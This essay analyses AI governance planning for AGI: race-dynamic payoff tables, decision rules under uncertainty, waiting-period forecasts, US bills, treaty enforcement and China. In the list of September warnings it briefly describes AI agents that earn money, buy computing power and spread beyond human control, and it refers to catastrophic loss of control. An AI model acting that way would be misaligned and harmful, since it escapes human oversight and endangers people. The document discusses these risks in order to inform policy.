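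Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things and hides political choices about which abilities matter and who benefits from them. They want researchers to pursue specific goals instead, and to let a wider range of people choose those goals.

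An exercise that Conitzer joined in October 2026 lends them some support. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, asked his working group to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person withdrew because he could not imagine any reasonable list. Over two sessions, the others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing computer security weaknesses to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

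Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they had different futures in mind. Some pictured today's AI with much greater skill at hacking and mathematics. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots on its own but for reasons that people can follow. In the strangest version, people can't understand what the AI is doing, and for it to consult them would be like a family asking its dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would help a great deal in the first future and perhaps not at all in the last.

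This is a serious problem for anyone who plans for "AGI" without saying what it is. But planners can name a capability instead. *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, concerns "automated AI development", which is easier to observe, and never mentions AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also mainly criticize AGI as a goal, and planners can prepare for advanced AI without wanting it or knowing exactly how capable it will be.

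### Plans that make things worse

The most damaging objection is that planning for AGI has already increased the danger. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if Google developed AGI alone. Some of its staff left over safety concerns and founded Anthropic in 2021. People planning for AGI thus created two of the companies now racing to build it. The method that Christiano and colleagues developed to make AI follow human preferences also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which intensified the race.

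Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon thinks Anthropic raced to get there first because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory. Every competitor can reason the same way, and the more dangerous it thinks its rivals are, the faster it will go.

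At the FAR.AI event, some people described the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Others rejected that description. An example shows how both could be right. Two companies each choose whether to race toward self-improving AI or wait. If both wait, each gains 6. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 5 on average. But any race may end in a disaster, in which case each company gains nothing and loses 100. The table shows what one company can expect.

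| | 1% chance of disaster | 10% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 8.9 | −1 |
| Both race | 4 | −5.5 |
| Only the other company races | −1 | −10 |

When the chance of disaster is 1%, the companies face a Prisoner's Dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 instead of the 6 they would get if both waited. When the chance is 10%, a company should wait if it trusts its rival to wait, and race only if it expects the rival to race. In this example, the switch between the two situations comes at about 3.6%. Above that level, the companies' problem is whether they can trust each other, and inspections and agreements could help.

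US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. If China is certain to race, his conclusion follows in both columns. But in the right-hand column, China would also prefer to wait if it believed the United States would, so his conclusion there depends on whether his assumption is true. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 10% to 20%, even joining a race that had already begun would be a mistake, with an expected result of −16 instead of −10.

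Some people who work on American security are less sure than Bessent. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an Institute for Security and Technology survey of national security practitioners, found that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for no longer pushing to keep America's lead. They answered before the summer's security incidents.

Planning could also protect the companies that are already ahead. A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion in sales, but half the revenue of one with $20 million. Huxiu reports that critics of *Pacing the Frontier* accused leading laboratories of trying to change the rules through regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote on the same day that preaching AI doom and centralizing control was more dangerous, although Meta's chief scientist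 had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. China has called the American push for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, makes nearly the opposite accusation. He says that technology companies call for regulation in public while paying lobbyists to stop it, and he points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that saw audits as a way to keep rivals out would be unlikely to fight them. But it could oppose audits and still favor another rule that benefits it, so policymakers have to check for self-interest rule by rule. Exempting small developers would solve part of the problem, but large ones could still influence the rules that apply to them.

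### Resilience instead of prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare by making society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever AI turns out to be. Stronger computer security and better reporting of accidents would help against criminals using today's models as well as against anything more advanced. They are much more critical of attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organizations. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, such restrictions would give a handful of companies great power and leave everyone dependent on them, so one failure could affect the whole world.

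Resilience is a form of planning, so the disagreement here is smaller than the labels make it seem. Laura Weidinger, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, argued in her comment that a technology even as transformative as electricity needs to be introduced deliberately. Sarma and colleagues, coming from the other side, note that preparations for a hard scenario are often useful in an easier one.

The main dispute is about harm that cannot be undone. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack and defend itself better against the next one. This kind of resilience works as long as serious failures start small and leave time to learn. If the first serious failure were a permanent loss of control over AI, only measures taken beforehand would help. Narayanan and Kapoor think a sudden loss of control is unlikely, because laws and institutions slow down the use of AI. Their case is therefore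 stronger if change is gradual, whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2070, and weaker if AI can improve itself very quickly inside a laboratory, where those laws and institutions have little effect.

### What researchers want now

AI researchers used to be evenly divided about the pace of development. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% said faster, and 27% chose the speed at the time, according to The Decoder. Those who wanted "much faster" progress outnumbered those who wanted "much slower" by three to one. In the London survey of 2024, four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% were in favor, according to Tech Brew (2025). About half also thought AGI was inevitable, so a fair number expected it without favoring the fastest possible development.

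The public warnings of 2026 came from people much closer to the most powerful systems. In January, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that countries could agree on one (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, which followed in July, calls for the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools are for use only if a slowdown becomes necessary. Someone who thinks today's pace is fine could therefore sign *Pacing the Frontier* to have the option of slowing down later.

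The warnings in September went further:

- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.
- Coxon said when he resigned that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".
- Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.
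- Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread beyond human control.
- Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave human extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.
- Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

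People often reply that such warnings advertise how powerful the companies' products are. Conitzer doubts that any company would choose to market a product by describing the damage it could do, and his impression is that many of the employees are sincere. Coxon also gave up his job, which makes it less likely that he was advertising his former employer. Sincere people can still be wrong, though. Several of these six work on safety because they already thought AI was dangerous, so the six are not a representative sample of opinion even within their own companies. Their 10% figures are far above what most forecasters give. But they know the state of the safety work better than outsiders do, so Pachocki's and Hubinger's admissions that it is not ready deserve more weight than anyone's percentage.

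An autumn survey of AI researchers suggests that worry has spread well beyond the laboratories' safety teams. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, whereas 35% wanted slower progress in 2023. Some of the increase may come from the wording, because people are more cautious about frontier systems than about AI in general. The result also depends on which researchers chose to answer. The majority includes both people who would slow development slightly and people who would stop it altogether, and a government would need to know how many held each view.

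Even if most researchers want a slowdown, they can't bring one about alone. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' competing incentives could make one unlikely. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. The first treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear arsenals took two and a half years of talks, and by then each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Nobody can yet count AI training runs that way, so governments that might want an agreement in 2030 have reason to start working on verification now.

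## How can anyone plan without knowing the date or the outcome?

Work on verifying a treaty makes sense for a government that may want one in 2030, but it would achieve little if superintelligence arrived in 2028. Most measures have this problem because they take time to work. Planners speak of "deep uncertainty" when people can't agree on the odds of different futures, or even on a list of them. Waiting for agreement doesn't help, since experts may go on disagreeing about AGI until it arrives. Planners therefore look for policies that do reasonably well in many futures and that they can change later, instead of the best policy for the most likely future.

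### Too early or too late

One argument for preparing now is that preparing too early looks like a much smaller mistake than preparing too late. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050 and governments prepared in the 2020s, they will have trained experts and built testing centers long before they needed them.

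Sarma and colleagues present this argument and then the case against relying on it. They include the familiar objections that planning neglects present harms and protects large companies. They also point out that premature rules may hamper people who use AI for defense, and that nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. People therefore tend to overlook the harm done by too much caution, whereas everyone would notice a disaster. The argument also puts no clear limit on spending, because a terrible enough catastrophe could justify almost any amount.

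The comparison works best for measures that are cheap and easy to undo. A government that trains 200 AI evaluators too early can give them other work. Banning large training runs twenty years too early would deny people whatever medical benefits those models could have brought in that time, and lifting the ban would not undo that loss.

### Three policies and three dates

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of plan depends on the decision rule. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2028, 2035 or 2055, with chances of 10%, 30% and 60%. A government can wait, prepare moderately at a cost of 10 units, or prepare for the shortest timeline at a cost of 30. The date columns show its total loss, which is the cost of preparing plus any harm that preparation fails to prevent. If AGI comes in 2055, a government that waited still has to prepare, but it spends only 5 because by then it knows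 what to prepare for.

| Invented example | 2028 (10%) | 2035 (30%) | 2055 (60%) | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 50 | 5 | 28 | 60 |
| Prepare moderately | 80 | 20 | 10 | **20** | 40 |
| Prepare for the shortest timeline | 40 | 30 | 30 | 31 | **25** |

A policy's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. For waiting, it is 0.1 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 5 = 28. A policy's regret is how much more it loses than the best policy for the date AGI actually arrives. If AGI arrives in 2028, waiting loses 100 and the best policy loses 40, so waiting has a regret of 60. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that people who don't know the odds should choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

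Here the most urgent policy, preparing for the shortest timeline, ranks last under the expected-loss rule, behind even waiting, but first under the maximum-regret rule.

Expected loss is the better guide for someone who trusts the probabilities. If the probability of the 2028 date rose above about 29%, and the other two dates kept their relative odds, preparing for the shortest timeline would also have the lowest expected loss. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the probability above that threshold, while the typical LEAP expert puts it far below.

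The regret rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when nobody agrees on them. But it would lead to the same choice even if the chance of AGI in 2028 were one in a million. The choice also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose the government could also subsidize faster AI development, with losses of 130 if AGI arrives in 2028 and 70 if it arrives in 2035, but a gain of 20 if it arrives in 2055, because people would enjoy better tools for decades. Neither rule would choose this policy. But adding it doubles the largest regret of preparing for the shortest timeline, from 25 to 50, because the subsidy would do so much better if AGI comes late. Moderate preparation, whose largest regret is still 40, becomes the choice under both rules. The most cautious policy had looked better than it was because the table left out the benefits of faster progress.

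### Measures that suit most dates

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some build general abilities, so they are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from methods nobody has invented yet. These policies include developing technical expertise inside government, creating ways to test AI systems and track their progress, and setting up forums where countries can coordinate.

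Other policies make sense only on certain timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements suit a short timeline, while waiting to see what happens to jobs suits a long one. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state their assumptions about timelines openly, so that they know what to reconsider when the evidence changes.

Their advice on jobs also shows how to keep options open. A government can wait for layoffs before it spends heavily on retraining and unemployment benefits, but creating the programs, finding room in the budget and passing the laws takes years. So it should start that work now and decide later how much to spend.

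One item on their list is more debatable. They think governments should support AI research and computing infrastructure continuously, whatever their timelines, because stopping and starting is expensive and could let competitors get ahead. This advice holds for every timeline only if faster American progress is good in every plausible future. Someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence in 2028 would disagree, because the subsidy would bring it closer.

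### Triggers

A government can switch between the policies in the table as it learns more. Suppose it prepares moderately but switches to the most urgent program if a warning sign appears, and the sign always appears in time if AGI is coming in 2028. If this cuts the 2028 loss from 80 to 60, the expected loss falls to 18 and the largest regret to 20. The new policy then beats all three original ones under both rules.

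False alarms could cancel that benefit. If each one wastes 20 units on preparation, the government gains on average from acting on the sign only if the sign appears in fewer than one in nine of the futures in which AGI comes later.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two possible triggers for reassessing long timelines: AI that can complete multi-week software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

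Estimates of how close AI is to these thresholds depend on who is measuring. At the current pace on METR's tidy tasks, AI would be able to complete two-week projects around March 2027, but OpenAI's and Google's data on their employees' work suggest that it is nowhere near that. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August is the share of research work that Claude led, but Claude may not have "substantially automated" all of that work, since people can still do much of a task that Claude leads. A usable trigger therefore has to specify a measurement, a success rate and an organization that companies can't pressure.

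Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. People disagree about what each milestone means, and the right response depends on circumstances that change quickly and that nobody can foresee. When Sarma and colleagues listed their indicators in early 2026, they described models as well below expert level on FrontierMath. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on the benchmark's hardest tier.

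Not knowing the date or the outcome is a good reason not to fix the response in advance, but a government can still commit to making a decision. For example, a law could require a regulator to publish an assessment within 30 days of a trigger and either tighten the rules or explain why not. Officials could still use their judgment, but they could not quietly ignore the situation.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

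Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how the date would change under different policies, to show governments the effect of their own actions. Several such forecasts appeared in November and December 2026.

The most detailed work concerns a "waiting period", during which a company could not use a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed starting with 60 to 90 days and is trying 14 days at his own company. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate the effects of a waiting period. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) examines a different measure, a limit on the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable.

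| Policy | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
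| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Because a 60-day wait applies to every new model, the total delay can exceed 60 days. It is still modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

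These estimates are less independent than they look, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the other forecasters work there. The model's odds for the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic had also been very low. The comparisons between policies are probably more reliable than the exact delays, since a mistake in the model would tend to affect every row. The table doesn't show how much harm each delay would prevent. Four extra months would help if researchers used them to fix a known security problem, but might achieve nothing if nobody knew how to align a superintelligence.

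### What the plans of 2026 assume

Of these plans, the one in Jurkovic's *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) assumes the shortest timeline. Jurkovic thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody slows development. He therefore urges most people who work on AI safety without technical training to drop projects that won't produce results within 6 to 12 months, and to press AI companies or the California government for a pause or a severe slowdown instead. He thinks they should wait to lobby Washington until there is an incident about ten times as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face.

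This is a good plan if he is right about the date. If AGI arrives in 2035, people who followed his advice will have abandoned projects they had time to finish. A movement can reduce that risk by having some people prepare for 2028 and others for later dates, which one person can't easily do.

Anthropic also assumes that little time is left. Its chief executive calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but says that companies need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and wants laws to prevent companies from letting it do so. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

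*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

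Anthropic's next model may come out six weeks later, which is expensive for a company with close rivals. But its research continues in the meantime, so the model can start training with better methods, and the delay does almost nothing to slow AI down. It could still do a lot to protect a powerful model before it exists, depending on how much security and alignment improved during the six weeks.

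Amodei wrote earlier in the fall that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait, the initial period he proposes, would gain only about four months. His proposed law might gain more time, because he also wants a government agency to be able to lengthen the wait substantially.

The most ambitious plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without government action, it would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and develop AI slowly under shared rules. They publish their research so that others can check it, and Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that they should reveal "everything but the model weights". Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who introduced the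 scenario in a July post of the same name, stress that it is a recommendation rather than a prediction.

The AI Futures Project tests a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. If nobody can write one, the policy is probably weaker than it looked. The method is good for exposing missing steps, such as who inspects a data center and what happens if they find a violation. It can also mislead, because added detail makes a story feel more believable even though each added event makes it less likely.

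The plan still works if superintelligence would otherwise take until 2035, although the restrictions might start earlier than necessary. It fails if superintelligence comes before the 2029 agreement. Members of the same group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before their fictional agreement. They have changed their advice too. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the United States might begin with its own rules and seek an international agreement afterward. By December, Lifland wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate with China. Adaptive planning requires changing a plan as the evidence changes, but each version gives politicians a more drastic proposal and less time to consider it.

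*Pacing the Frontier* assumes less about the date. It says that AI companies "could be close to automating AI research", but asks only for the option to slow down. If AI research turns out to be hard to automate, the main loss is the money spent on tools that nobody needed yet.

An option is useful only if it is ready in time. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote in his comment that people must build the tools "before we need them". Larsen and Dean describe a tool that companies could probably introduce quickly. Each company would regularly report how much of its computing power goes to customers, safety work and capabilities research, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their illustration, capabilities research gets 64%. Governments could use the reports only for monitoring, or later to enforce a cap.

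The bills before Congress allow the most time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast a company's AI becomes more capable.

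Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in June 2027, those parts would take effect in December 2028, decades before the median LEAP expert expects AGI but at least a year after the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, which suits a short timeline better. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also adapt as the technology changes and let states adopt stronger protections.

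June 2027 may be optimistic. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

### Enforcement

A company can abandon a voluntary measure whenever it becomes too expensive. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined other organizations in telling Senate leaders that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. Nolan reports that people in the industry have their own reason to want outside enforcement, because no company can credibly slow down alone while less cautious rivals keep going.

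Binding rules are hard to apply. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models but expects constant arguments over which ones are too dangerous, because the science of measuring the risk is immature. A cap on computing power avoids some of those arguments, since auditors can count chips and check what they are used for. But a company could label capabilities research as safety research or product testing, and the auditors would need enough technical knowledge to notice.

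An international agreement would be even harder to enforce. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a treaty that limits the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Unless countries could shut down each other's chips, the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation. Better data and methods would also keep improving AI under a fixed limit, so the treaty would only slow progress.

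Such a treaty also needs a way to end. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Lennart Finke examined for the paper sets out criteria for when it has done its job and can lapse. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. A requirement that AI be "safe enough" addresses the right question, but governments and companies with a stake in the answer will disagree about whether AI meets it. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, during which a new organization works out the conditions for safe development.

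In extraordinary circumstances, countries could leave the treaty after four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months, so the remaining members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building one. Disputes over withdrawal are still likely. For example, the United Nations does not accept that North Korea legitimately left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but North Korea has nuclear weapons.

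### China

Treasury Secretary Bessent makes the most common objection to an American slowdown, which is that China would continue. According to Axios, he said "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead on AI. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not get ahead. He wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety, and he welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline for AI incidents.

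Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because less capable American models would leave Chinese developers less to copy. Those developers learn partly by training their models on the output of American models, and might also steal American methods.

The strength of this answer depends on how much Chinese progress relies on copying. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Suppose the lead is nine months and the United States slows its own progress by a year. If China doesn't slow, it ends up three months ahead. If it loses six months because it has less to copy, the United States keeps a three-month lead. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to tell which case is closer to the truth. Neither would allow the many years of delay that Lifland thinks are necessary, which is why he considers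 an agreement with China essential.

The objection applies to some plans more than others. Better security makes American models harder to steal, so it can protect the lead even if it takes six weeks to put in place. Outside evaluators and audited reports on computing power require companies to give up some secrecy and staff time, but barely slow them down. A country that fears losing to China can adopt all of these measures and still refuse a long pause.

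### Can institutions keep up?

All of these plans rely on governments to act competently at some point, and foreign policy experts are pessimistic about that. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed its members and people at similar institutions between April and June 2026. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports that 362 people responded and that more than 80% expected international AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent by 2035.

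In CFR's survey *AI and the Next Global Order*, only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI. The question was in the third section, which at least 119 respondents never answered, so the 5% represents about a dozen of some 240 people. It also doesn't mean the other 95% predicted failure, because they could answer "Neither lagging nor keeping pace". Most respondents lived in North America, and only 39% considered themselves familiar with technical developments in AI. Their limited technical familiarity matters less than it would in a survey about when AGI will arrive, since the question was mainly about courts and regulators.

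The survey also asked what might change the outlook. Respondents rated several events separately, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident within three years would make governance more coherent. Many thought the same of a binding treaty. In their summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% called an accident the most likely trigger for change, but respondents did not choose a most likely trigger.

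The security break-in at Hugging Face happened a few weeks after the survey closed. By early December, members of Congress had produced three serious bills to regulate frontier AI but had not passed any.
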